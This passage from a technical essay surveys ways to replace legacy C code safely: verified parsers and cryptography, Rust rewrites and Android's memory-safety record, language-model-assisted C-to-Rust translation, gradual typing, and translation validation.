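A replacement has to work for existing users, who rely on what the old component actually does, and documentation describes only part of that. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. Users usually do this unintentionally, because they move on once their code works. At Amazon's scale, a rule about milliseconds that looked irrelevant to the engineers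 changed the answers to real requests. In access control, a changed answer wrongly denies or grants someone access.

Copying the old behaviour also copies its bugs, and comparing the two versions can't reveal a bug they share. The UVC fuzzer would never have flagged the wrong buffer size, because both versions used it. To find such bugs, someone has to state a requirement that doesn't come from the old code, such as that the UVC parser's buffer must be big enough to hold the frame. Amazon's 52 lemmas served this purpose, but they could only catch violations of rules that somebody had thought to write down.

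Requirements can also come from maintainers. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes one such requirement for Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate. For any bytes a program sends, Binder's decoder must return either a valid object or an error code, and never panic. The company proved that it does, with one unproved assumption about the sizes of data types.

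A copied bug can also become harder to remove, because it now appears in a formal specification, where it looks intentional. It seems best to reproduce the old behaviour first and correct it later, as a separate and visible change to the specification. Amazon's process allows for this. Before adding a feature, engineers can prove that the new specification is backward compatible with the old one, and only then change the code. Some old behaviour should obviously be corrected at once. When Klaus's team deliberately put the 2024 bug back into both versions of the UVC parser, the C wrote outside its buffer and the Rust panicked, a difference nobody would want to remove. The team marked and documented every place where the Rust departed from the C.

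The problem would be worst for a program meant to replace an attention head, because the head has no documentation or maintainers' rules to check its past behaviour against.

### Generated parsers in Hyper-V

About a decade after the unfinished attempt to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft added verified code to the hypervisor's networking by taking on a much smaller task. The Virtual Switch, which passes network traffic to and from virtual machines, runs inside the host's kernel and receives messages that a hostile virtual machine may have written. In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) describe replacing the handwritten C that parsed these messages with verified parsers, while leaving the rest of the switch unverified.

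Their tool, EverParse3D, generates a parser from a description of the message format. The descriptions look like C type definitions with conditions added. For example, the header of a TCP packet has a field, DataOffset, giving the position of the data in units of four bytes. Its description includes the condition

20 ≤ 4 × DataOffset ≤ SegmentLength

because the fixed part of the header takes up 20 bytes and the data can't begin after the packet ends. The researchers proved a library of small parsers correct, along with the rules for combining them, so each new format gets its proof automatically. About 5,000 lines of description produced more than 23,000 lines of C for Virtual Switch, and the tool took 82 seconds to process them on a laptop.

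The generated code accepts only messages that fit the description, stays within its memory and never overflows. It also never reads the same byte twice, because a virtual machine may share the memory that holds the message. If the host checked a length and then read it again when copying the data, the virtual machine could replace it with a much larger one between the two reads. EverParse3D's parsers prevent this by checking and copying each value in a single pass.

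Microsoft would deploy the parsers only if they caused no loss of function and added at most 2% to the processing time per byte. The parsers met both conditions, and in some configurations were slightly faster than the old code because they avoided some copying. Several of Microsoft's fuzzers then stopped being effective, because the new parsers rejected all their malformed inputs and the tests never reached the code behind the parsers. That code still needed testing because the proof did not cover it, so Swamy and colleagues began helping the fuzzing teams use the format descriptions to generate valid messages.

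Writing the descriptions took careful work, since some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years. One had originally allowed padding before its data, but Microsoft decided that padding was wasteful in a message where speed mattered, so the description allows none. In cases like this, someone has to decide what the format should allow now, as well as find out what it once allowed. Users of the parsers also have to trust the F* proof checker, the solver behind it and the tools that translate the descriptions into F* and the result into C.

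### Cryptography

Public standards for cryptography usually specify the exact output. Two correct implementations of a hash function must return the same output for every input, so a replacement has much less accidental behaviour to preserve.

HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Microsoft and the French institute INRIA wrote and verified in F*, then compiled to C. Mozilla (2017) announced that Firefox would use HACL*'s version of Curve25519, an algorithm two computers use to agree on a secret key, and believed this made Firefox the first major browser with formally verified cryptographic primitives. According to a later post by Mozilla, verified versions of two more algorithms, ChaCha20 and Poly1305, followed in Firefox 60, and three subsequent releases made the verified code faster. Mozilla later replaced the 32-bit version of Curve25519 with one from another verified project,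 Fiat-Crypto. Replacing one implementation with another is fairly easy when both follow the same standard.

Microsoft is now rewriting its own library, SymCrypt, in Rust. Windows and Azure use the library, which was originally written mostly in C. When Microsoft announced the project in June 2025, it promised to keep the existing C functions as the interface to the Rust code, so that programs calling the library would not have to change. Some users compile SymCrypt themselves and can't easily adopt Rust, so a separate tool translates the verified Rust back into C for them.

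SymCrypt's engineers write ordinary Rust, which Aeneas translates into Lean, whereas Amazon's engineers and HACL*'s developers had to write their code in a language designed for proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for ML-KEM, which establishes shared keys in a way meant to resist quantum computers, and SHA-3, a hash function. The Rust versions of both are already in test builds of Windows.

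The Lean specification of ML-KEM follows the official standard loop by loop, so cryptographers can compare the two side by side. It is also executable, so the team can check it against the official test cases. One step of the algorithm, the number-theoretic transform, converts an array of 256 numbers representing a polynomial into a form that is quicker to multiply. A theorem establishes that if the input array represents a valid polynomial, the Rust function for this step returns exactly the array defined in the specification. AI agents write many of the proofs and help draft the specifications, while people review the specifications and the main theorems. According to Lean's developers, Son Ho of the SymCrypt team has said that the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

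The fastest versions of these algorithms use special processor instructions, and the proofs rely on small, hand-reviewed models of some of those instructions. The proofs don't cover timing leaks, so Microsoft tests the compiled code for them with a separate tool, Revizor. ML-KEM is a recent algorithm, so its C version had little time to acquire users who depend on its quirks. Replacing SymCrypt's older algorithms will better test how well the approach works as a retrofit.

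### Which components suit this method

Parsers, cryptographic functions and policy engines take data, return an answer and keep little or no state between calls, so engineers can run two versions on the same input and compare the answers. That would not work for a scheduler, because its correct choice depends on timing and on everything else the machine is doing, and two different choices may both be right. Linux's TCP code would not be easy to extract either, because it is closely tied to the rest of the networking code.

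These components also have requirements that someone can state briefly and without consulting the old code. Microsoft's *EverParse* defines correctness for a parser and its matching serializer, the function that writes messages out as bytes, partly by this equation:

parse(serialize(message)) = message

The round-trip property means that writing out any message and reading it back returns the original. This is harder to prove for document formats that nest structures to any depth. According to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), commercial uses of verified parser generators have mostly involved flat network packets.

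Verified replacements also pay off most where hostile data first enters a system, because a single missing check there can expose everything behind it.

Proofs for small components of this kind are becoming quick and inexpensive to produce. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an experimental Zstandard decompressor written in Lean. Several language models could prove that its decoding tables were well formed in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20-a-month subscription, though they had to change the table-building code. An AI has also converted the whole zlib compression library to Lean, with a proof that decompression reverses compression. But the experimental Zstandard decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one, while Hyper-V's limit on slowdown was 2%.

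## Rewriting in a memory-safe language

Verified replacements each need their own specification and proof, so most are small. Programmers can protect far more code, though less thoroughly, without writing a specification for each program if they use a language whose compiler rules out memory errors. For code that would otherwise be in C or C++, that language is usually Rust.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

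Every value in a Rust program has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. If the programmer assigns the value to a second variable, that variable becomes the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first. Plain numbers are an exception because the program copies them. Other code can borrow a value through a reference. At any moment, a value can have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it, and no reference may outlast the owner. For instance, code can't append to a growable list while it holds a reference to an item in the list, because appending might move the items and leave the reference pointing at freed memory.

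The copying function looks like this in Rust:

```rust
fn copy(dst: &mut [u8], src: &[u8]) {
    for i in 0..src.len() {
        dst[i] = src[i];
    }
}
```

Here `&mut [u8]` is a reference to a run of bytes that the function may change, and it carries the run's length. The C version required that the two regions not overlap, but nothing enforced this. The Rust compiler enforces it at every call, because no other reference to the destination may be in use while the function can change it. It also rules out the C version's mistake with the counter, since Rust requires an explicit conversion to compare integers of different types. The length of each region is often unknown at compile time, so the compiler inserts a check at each access. If the destination is too short, the program panics instead of writing past the end.

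The compiler would also accept a version that filled the destination with zeros, because it has no postcondition to check. It does not prevent panics either, one of which contributed to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, as Wallach (2026) notes in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*.

Memory safety is a weak guarantee, but it scales because the compiler checks each function separately, using only the signatures of the functions it calls. Programmers who change the code only have to recompile it, because there is no separate proof to repair.

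Rust's rules also reject some correct programs, such as those that control hardware directly or use lists in which each item points to both its neighbours. Programmers can write these by marking a block of code as unsafe. Code in the block may follow raw pointers, which the compiler does not track, and call functions marked as unsafe, including any written in C. The usual rules still apply to ordinary references. By convention, the programmer adds a comment explaining why the operation is safe, and wraps the block in a function that safe code can't misuse.

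If that explanation is wrong, the unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere relies on. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) states that the full guarantee holds only if neither the program nor any of its dependencies uses unsafe code. Few real programs meet this condition, since Rust's own standard library contains unsafe blocks. The trusted base therefore includes the compiler and every unsafe block the program depends on.

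### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. According to Google (2024), the share had fallen to 24% by 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of bug became more common.

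Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One bug is little data, but even if Google had missed four more, the density would still be about a thousandth of that in C and C++.

Rust also did better on measures unrelated to security. Google's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review.

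Nobody assigned the languages at random in these comparisons, so other differences may explain part of the gaps. Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages, but the tasks may still differ. If C++ changes more often go into old, tangled code, they would be riskier in any language. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs than those in the C and C++ code. These differences might explain a good part of the gap in rollbacks, but they are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap in memory errors, especially since the Rust compiler rejects most of the code that would cause such errors.

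#### Two bugs in unsafe code

The one potential vulnerability, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images. Unsafe code could write past the end of a buffer. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it impossible to exploit. Scudo surrounds large allocations with guard pages, which no code may touch, so the overflow crashed the program instead of silently corrupting memory.

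About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons why Google has found so few, including the checks that still apply inside the blocks and the extra attention reviewers give them.

In December 2025, Linux's developers assigned the first CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Rust code in the kernel. The bug was in Binder, though not in the decoder that Runtime Verification studied. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes an unsafe operation that removed an item from a linked list, which is safe only if no other thread is changing the same links. The programmer's comment served as an informal proof of safety, but it wrongly assumed that the item was always either in this list or in no list. Another function took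 the lock, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and then worked through them. If a second thread removed an item during that last step, both threads could change the same links at once and corrupt memory.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer who posts as gregkh (2025), pointed out that the bug only caused a crash, and that fixes to the kernel's C code received 159 CVEs the same day. These counts aren't adjusted for the amount of code in each language, and the kernel has far more C than Rust. Asked why Rust had had so few CVEs, Kroah-Hartman guessed in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* (2025) that the kernel had not been using much Rust.

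### Why most old code can stay in C

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, when memory bugs had already become much rarer. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. If developers leave code alone except to fix bugs, the number of vulnerabilities left after t years is

V(t) = V₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where V₀ is the number at the start and h is the half-life. Google's simulation of a growing codebase assumes that a vulnerability lasts 2.5 years on average. With exponential decay, that means a half-life of 2.5 × ln 2, or about 1.73 years. Code that starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities would then have 1,000 × 2^(−5/1.73), or about 135, after five years.

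If the team keeps writing C and adds 400 new vulnerabilities a year, the total stays at 1,000, because people find and fix just as many. If the team writes half its new code in Rust and so adds only 200 a year, the total falls to about 570 after five years and eventually levels off at 500. Five-year-old code has about a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code, so writing a new file in Rust prevents far more of them than rewriting an old file of the same length.

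Google used the exponential formula to calculate, from average vulnerability lifetimes, that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Because the calculation assumes the formula, the figures are not independent evidence for it. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues is better evidence. By Google's account, it found that most vulnerabilities were in new or recently changed code. Google had seen the same pattern in Android's memory bugs. Android's later record also fits, although Google was also making its C and C++ safer in those years and thinks this may have helped.

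The half-life also depends on how hard people look for bugs. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same components. *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports another 85 fixes in December. These totals include every kind of flaw. If much of the increase comes from better searching, old code contained more vulnerabilities than anyone had estimated.

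Some old code is still worth rewriting, because an attacker needs only one surviving bug, such as the one in Linux's webcam parser. Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions, because these parsers handle data from any website. Neural networks don't mature as old code does, because retraining can change every weight at once.

### Translating old C automatically

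Rewriting by hand is expensive. Wallach, who manages a translation programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

C2Rust, an older tool, translates C mechanically and preserves its behaviour. Wallach's example is a short C program that greets the user by a name typed on the command line. C2Rust's version is about ten times as long, keeps its main logic in unsafe code and still crashes if the user gives no name. A handwritten Rust version is short and safe, and prints an empty name instead. More than 90% of the functions in C2Rust's output remain unsafe, according to *C2RustXW* (2026), so the translation provides little of Rust's memory-safety guarantee.

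Wallach's programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), has funded six teams since June 2025. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the goal is to produce code of the same quality and style as a skilled Rust developer's. That rules out C2Rust's approach. Most recent systems use language models, which can restructure code but also make mistakes.

IDEAS, Intel's system for TRACTOR, works through a program one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that others depend on. A language model translates each piece, and a compiler setting rejects any unsafe code. IDEAS then adds a temporary wrapper so that the remaining C can call the new Rust, and runs any available tests on the combined program. *ENCRUST* (Sim and Cho, 2026) also replaces functions one by one in a working program, then has an agent remove unsafe code whose removal requires changes across the program.

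*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, which divides a program by feature instead. For a JavaScript interpreter, agents first strip down the C version until it can only print fixed text. They translate this reduced version into Rust, then restore features such as arithmetic and regular expressions in stages, testing the whole program at each stage.

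| System | Programs translated | Unsafe code left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCRUST | 15 programs and libraries, 197,706 lines in total | Some, but substantially less | Passed all the tests used |
| IDEAS | 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines | None, apart from temporary wrappers | 70 or 75 projects passed every test, depending on the model |
| IDEAS | A Git command-line program, about 112,000 lines | None | Compiled, but several commands crashed |
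| Reboot | Six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines | None | Passed all the tests supplied, and 62% to 92% of unseen tests |

In Reboot, the agents kept working until their translations of the C programs passed every supplied test, but the worst translation failed more than a third of the tests the agents had never seen. The supplied tests ran 74% to 88% of the lines in the C programs. Translation did improve safety. When the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, the memory errors among them disappeared. Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780 and needed at most 11 brief interventions from a person. Most of the translated programs ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the originals.

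For Git, Intel withheld the tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. The translation cost about $2,500. One crash came from code that compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which safe Rust allows. Other functions were missing or were only placeholders. After eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of model use, `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one large repository. The models in these trials were weaker than some Intel used elsewhere in the project, so the results probably understate what is now possible.

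Wallach argues that translating an old program is easier than producing evidence that the translation is equivalent to the original, because old programs often lack good tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, at about $13 per library. The tests covered an average of 88% of the branches in the code and, as feedback for the translator, worked as well as tests written by experts. But tests based on the old program's behaviour will also preserve its bugs.

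### New bugs in rewritten tools

Ubuntu has replaced the GNU core utilities, such as `cp` and `ls`, with a Rust rewrite by the uutils project. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that the security company Zellic found 113 issues in the new tools between December 2025 and March 2026. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) notes that seven of the 73 issues from the audit's first round were critical.

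Forty-four of the issues received CVE numbers, and *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists and describes them. None of the 37 from CVE-2026-35338 to CVE-2026-35374 is a memory error. A typical one is in `mkfifo`, which creates a named pipe, a file that programs use to pass data to each other. The Rust version created the pipe with loose permissions, then looked it up by name to tighten them. Between the two steps, another user could replace the pipe with a link to a different file, and the program would change that file's permissions instead. The GNU version creates the pipe with the right permissions and refuses to follow links. Rust's ownership rules can't prevent this kind of race, because they apply to a program's own memory and the file system is shared with other programs.

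Some bugs arose from Rust's conventions. Its standard text type accepts only valid UTF-8, while a Unix filename can contain almost any bytes. As a result, `sort` could crash on some valid filenames, and `comm`, which compares files, silently replaced bytes that were not valid UTF-8. Other bugs were ordinary logic errors. `chmod` has an option that stops it from changing permissions on the whole file system, but the check recognised only `/`, not equivalent paths such as `/../`.

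The GNU tools have memory bugs too. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* (2026) announced fixes for several flaws in them, including one that let `sort` read memory before the start of a buffer. Safe Rust would have prevented that read. But the GNU tools had also accumulated decades of fixes for races and odd filenames, and the rewrite lost some of them. By the half-life argument, a rewrite immediately removes the remaining memory errors but introduces new logic errors that nobody has had time to find.

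Ubuntu made the Rust tools the default in version 25.10 so that users could test them before the next long-term release. It kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in 26.04 because of the races. Funk, who contributes to the GNU tools, still found three of the listed bugs in a fully updated copy of that release. Holwerda (2026) reports in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* that the uutils developers later fixed the races and that version 26.10 uses Rust for all three commands.

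## Mixing checked and unchecked code: gradual typing and gradual verification

A C program partly rewritten in Rust has a boundary between code the compiler has checked and C code it hasn't. If a C function returns a bad pointer, the Rust code may well use it. Gradual typing deals with a similar boundary by testing values as they cross it, so the checked code can rely on its types whatever the unchecked code does.

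Researchers developed gradual typing for languages such as Python, JavaScript and Racket, in which programmers don't have to declare types. In such a language, a value of the wrong type causes an error only when the running program tries to use it, for instance by adding one to a piece of text. This makes large programs hard to maintain. Tobin-Hochstadt, Felleisen and colleagues recall in *Migratory Typing* that developers returning to old code had to work out again what each function accepted. In 2006, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen proposed pairing each untyped language with a typed version, so that developers could convert a program step by step. In their language, Typed Racket, developers convert one module at a time. In the same year, Siek and Taha described a finer-grained mixture in *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages*, in which programmers annotate individual function parameters.

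### The unknown type

Siek and Taha give every parameter without an annotation the type ?, meaning unknown. A type can also be partly unknown. For example, number × ? is the type of a pair whose first item is a number and whose second could be anything. An ordinary type checker tests whether the type of an argument equals the type that the function expects. Siek and Taha replace equality with a looser relation, consistency, written ~, which requires only that the known parts agree:

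T ~ T, T ~ ? and ? ~ T, for every type T

A → B ~ C → D, if A ~ C and B ~ D

The second line is for functions, where A → B is the type of a function that takes an A and returns a B.

Under these rules, int ~ ? and ? ~ bool, but int and bool are not consistent, so the relation is not transitive. If it were, any two types would be consistent by way of ?, and the checker would never find a mismatch. Siek and Taha's first attempt had this problem. It followed an older system by Thatte, which let code convert any value to the unknown type and back. The checker could accept a call that passed a boolean to a function on numbers by treating the boolean as unknown and then the unknown value as a number.

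Where two types are consistent but not identical, the compiler inserts a cast that tests the value at run time. Siek and Taha proved that a fully annotated program gets the same compile-time checking as in an ordinary typed language and needs no casts. They also proved that if a program passes the checker and finishes, it ends with either a value of the right type or a cast error, never the kind of undefined behaviour that C allows. Both proofs were checked in Isabelle.

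### A typed function called by untyped code

A cast to int takes a single test. Functions need more work, as this Python example shows.

```python
def add_one(y: int) -> int:
    return y + 1

def use(g):
    return g("2")

use(add_one)
```

The parameter g has the type ?, so the checker accepts the last line. Nothing is wrong with `add_one` when it crosses into the untyped code. The mistake comes later, when `use` calls it with text. The cast therefore hands over a wrapper in place of the function itself:

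```python
def wrapper(z):
    if not isinstance(z, int):
        raise TypeError("blame the caller")
    return add_one(z)
```

Wadler (2015), in *A complement to blame*, gives the general rule. He writes M : A ⇒p B for a cast of M from type A to type B, where p is a blame label that identifies the cast. When a program applies a cast function V to an argument W, the cast splits in two:

(V : A→B ⇒p A′→B′) W ⟶ (V (W : A′ ⇒p̄ A)) : B ⇒p B′

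The wrapper casts the argument, runs the function and casts the result. Because the argument comes from outside the function, its cast has the complementary label p̄. In the example, A and B are int, and A′ and B′ are unknown:

(add_one : int→int ⇒p ?→?) "2"

⟶ (add_one ("2" : ? ⇒p̄ int)) : int ⇒p ?

⟶ blame p̄

Blame p̄ means that the code surrounding the cast, here `use`, was at fault, whereas blame p would mean that the function inside the cast was. The program stops before any of `add_one` runs.

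Wrappers are also necessary in the other direction. *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing* (Siek, Vitousek and colleagues, 2015) describes a typed function that estimates the slope of another function by calling it at two nearby points. A programmer gives it an untyped function that returns a number for positive inputs and nothing for the rest. No algorithm can determine in advance what an arbitrary function will return, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The wrapper therefore checks each result as it arrives. When a negative input produces no number, the error occurs inside the correct typed function, but the blame label points to the call that supplied the faulty untyped function.

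### The blame theorem and the gradual guarantee

Wadler's blame theorem covers casts between two types when one is a more precise version of the other. For example, int → int is a more precise version of ?. If such a cast fails, the blame falls on the less precisely typed side. The theorem doesn't rule out failure, and it doesn't mean that the untyped code is at fault, since the annotation may be wrong. If a programmer declares that a function takes an int when it would work for any number, an untyped caller that passes 2.5 will get the blame for the programmer's mistake.

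Under the gradual guarantee, which Siek and colleagues introduced, a program that type-checks still does after someone deletes type annotations, and if it produced a value before, it produces an equivalent value afterwards. It also still type-checks after someone adds annotations, as long as they are correct, meaning that they match some fully annotated version that type-checks. A wrong annotation can cause an error at compile time or at run time. The guarantee doesn't cover speed, and *Typed–Untyped Interactions* (2023) notes that it isn't meant to distinguish between ways of enforcing types.

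### Full, shallow and erased types

*A Spectrum of Type Soundness and Performance* (Greenman and Felleisen, 2018) compares three designs that enforce types to different degrees. For example, a typed function might declare a parameter as `Dict[str, int]`, a dictionary that maps text to integers, and an untyped caller might pass one containing the entry `"Ann": "high"`.

| | Full checks | Shallow checks | Erased types |
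|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the boundary | The whole type, either at once or through a wrapper | Only that the value is a dictionary | None |
| When the program finds the bad entry | On entry, or when code uses the wrapped dictionary | When typed code reads the entry | Perhaps never |
| What the annotation guarantees | Typed code gets only integers from the dictionary, and other code can't misuse it unnoticed | The value is a dictionary, and typed code tests each entry that it reads | Nothing about values from untyped code |
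| Examples | Typed Racket | Reticulated Python | TypeScript, mypy |

Shallow checks also make errors harder to trace. According to *Typed–Untyped Interactions*, they keep a form of type soundness but do not guarantee that blame falls on the right boundary.

With erased types, the compiler checks the annotations and then discards them. *GTP Benchmarks for Gradual Typing Performance* (University of Utah PLT group, 2023) describes these types as adding no run-time overhead but being unsound at the boundary between typed and untyped code. In TypeScript, the compiler would reject a direct call to `add_one` with the text "2". If the text arrived through untyped code, the call would run and return "21", because JavaScript's plus sign joins text.

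### The cost of partly typed programs

Full checks can be extremely slow. In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?*, Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues (2016) prepared typed and untyped versions of every module in twelve Racket programs and timed every possible mixture. A program with n modules has 2ⁿ mixtures, so the largest program, with 16 modules, had 65,536.

One of the programs finds the longest piece of text that two strings share. With all six of its modules typed, it ran about 30% faster than the untyped version, because the compiler could use the types to generate better code. But a developer who typed the module for tree labels first would have made the program 88 times slower than the untyped version. Typing a second module would have made it 104 times slower, and three more would have left it at about 100. The slowdown would have disappeared only with the sixth module. The modules constantly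 pass pieces of a tree to one another, and each crossing between typed and untyped code requires tests or wrappers, which took up 94% of the running time in the slowest mixture.

In three of the twelve programs, every mixture ran within three times the untyped program's time. In six others, at most a quarter of the mixtures did. Takikawa and colleagues concluded that, with the technology of the time, sound gradual typing was dead. But their method counts every mixture equally, and a developer can measure performance while adding types and avoid the slowest mixtures. Takikawa and colleagues acknowledged that Typed Racket's users seemed to have found ways around the bottlenecks.

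*Sound gradual typing only mostly dead* replied with results from Pycket, a compiler that tracks which operations a running program repeats and generates fast code for them. *Efficient Gradual Typing* (2018) reports that Pycket cut Typed Racket's overhead by 90%. If that cut applied evenly, a program that had run 105 times slower would still run about 11 times slower.

*Corpse Reviver* (Moy, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2020) removes checks before the program runs. The tool analyses the untyped code and tries to prove that it will never send a bad value across the boundary. Where the proof succeeds, the compiler can leave out the check. Checks had slowed a dozen test programs by a median of 3.5 times, and by 73.6 times at worst. The tool eliminated the overhead in most cases, and the worst remaining slowdown was 1.6 times.

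#### Static Python at Instagram

*Gradual Soundness* (Lu, Greenman and colleagues, 2022) describes Static Python, a language in which engineers at Instagram avoided slow checks by restricting what programmers could declare. Every cast takes constant time. An ordinary dictionary gets only a shallow check. Programmers who want a stronger check can use a `CheckedDict`, which carries a tag recording the types of its keys and values and tests every entry that untyped code writes to it. A typed function can then check the whole dictionary by reading its tag, however many entries it has.

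These restrictions make some changes harder. All code that creates a dictionary for such a function has to create the checked kind. The tags must also match exactly, so a function that expects a dictionary from text keys to integers rejects one whose values are declared as unknown type, and vice versa. Deleting part of an annotation can therefore break a working program, which violates the gradual guarantee. Static Python also has no precise types for functions passed as values, the case that needed a wrapper in the `add_one` example.

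By December 2021, Instagram had converted 541 of its web server's thousands of modules, 417 of them through a tool that generates code. Engineers ran the old and new versions on separate groups of machines and increased the load until both reached their limits. Together, the changes let the servers handle 3.7% more requests per second. This total is rough because it adds up measurements from different months, but it shows that the speedup from type-based optimisation can exceed the slowdown from the checks. When Lu and colleagues wrote a formal model of the language, they found 21 significant problems in the implementation, five of which broke the language's type guarantee.

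### How many bugs types would have caught

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, estimated the benefit of types from 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added annotations around the lines the fix changed, and ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker caught 60 of the bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they caught 63. TypeScript would have caught only 38 without the stricter handling of missing values that its developers had just added.

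The sample excludes bugs that programmers found before sharing their code, which are probably the ones that types catch most often. But the researchers knew where each bug was when they chose their annotations. They argue that this made little difference, because a team that used types throughout would already have annotated most of the surrounding code. Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were failures to implement the specification correctly, and catching most of these would require something closer to a proof of functional correctness.

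Both checkers erase their types, so developers could have caught all 63 bugs without any run-time checks. The case for sound types therefore has to rest on their other benefits. They stop bad values that arrive from untyped code, and they let the compiler optimise on the assumption that the annotations are true.

### From types to partial specifications

The same approach works for properties stronger than types. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as Nat, the integers that are at least zero. In one of Wadler's examples, a programmer casts a function on integers to Nat → Nat, and the program applies it twice, starting from 2. If the function adds one, the answer is 4. If it subtracts two, the first call returns 0, which is allowed, but the second returns −2, so the wrapper stops the program and blames the function.

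Many of these tests are unnecessary because a prover can determine their result in advance. Flanagan's hybrid type checking, as Siek and Taha describe it, passes each condition to an automatic theorem prover and inserts a run-time check only if the prover can neither prove nor disprove it. If integers are unbounded, adding one to a Nat always gives another Nat, so that version of the function would need no check on its result.

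Gradual verification extends this to preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, including unfinished ones. A programmer writes part of a condition and uses `?` for the rest. The verifier proves what it can from the written part. Where the proof needs more, the verifier may assume it, as long as the assumption doesn't contradict what the programmer wrote, and it adds a run-time check for that assumption. Gradual C0 is a research verifier that does this for a small, safe subset of C. As programmers fill in more of the specification, the verifier can prove more and leave less to check at run time.

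The C copying function required its callers to keep n within the counter's limit, but nobody checked that they did. A gradual verifier could insert a comparison of n with the limit before any call that it hadn't proved met this requirement. If n was too large, the program would then stop with an error instead of silently copying too few bytes. Each inserted check would add one comparison per call.

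### Which properties a boundary can test

The copying function has other preconditions that are harder to test. A couple of address comparisons can check that the two regions don't overlap. But a C pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to, so the C program, unlike the Rust version, can't check whether src points to n readable bytes.

All these systems need a decidable, fast test for values that cross the boundary. Testing whether a value is an integer is easy. Whether a function always returns a given type is undecidable in general, so gradual typing tests each result as the function returns it. Testing a large dictionary is slow unless, as in Static Python, the dictionary carries a type tag that trusted code keeps accurate.

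Stronger specifications make the second requirement harder to meet. Binary search finds an item among a million in about 20 comparisons, but only if the list is sorted, and confirming that takes nearly a million comparisons. Running the check on every call would cancel the time that binary search saves. A program could instead check the list once and prevent unchecked code from changing it afterwards, much as a `CheckedDict` controls what untyped code can write.

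Some properties can't be checked by testing a single value. Confidentiality in seL4 depends on whether an observer would see the same thing if a secret were different, and one run of the program doesn't reveal that. Somebody has to prove such a property about the code on both sides, or restrict what the unchecked side can reach. It is also unclear what a boundary test could look for in the vectors that pass between parts of a neural network, which have no tags or declared types.

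## Checking each output instead of the program that produced it

Gradual typing checks each value that untyped code passes to typed code, without verifying the code that produced it. The same approach works for a compiler, whose output is a whole program. Translation validation leaves the compiler unverified and checks every translation by comparing the source program with the compiled one. Engineers can instead prove once that the compiler always translates correctly, as Leroy did for CompCert.

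Leroy defines a validator as a function that takes a source program S and a compiled program C and returns true or false. It is sound if, for every S and C,

Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ C preserves the behaviour of S

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one is a correct translation of the other. A sound validator must therefore return false whenever it can't establish that a translation is correct, so it will reject some correct ones. An unverified compiler can be combined with a validator into a system that reports an error unless the validator returns true. If the validator has been proved sound, this system never outputs a wrong translation, however many bugs the compiler has. The guarantee is as strong as a verified compiler's, and the proof is easier as long as the validator is simpler than the compiler.

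### A faulty optimisation, step by step

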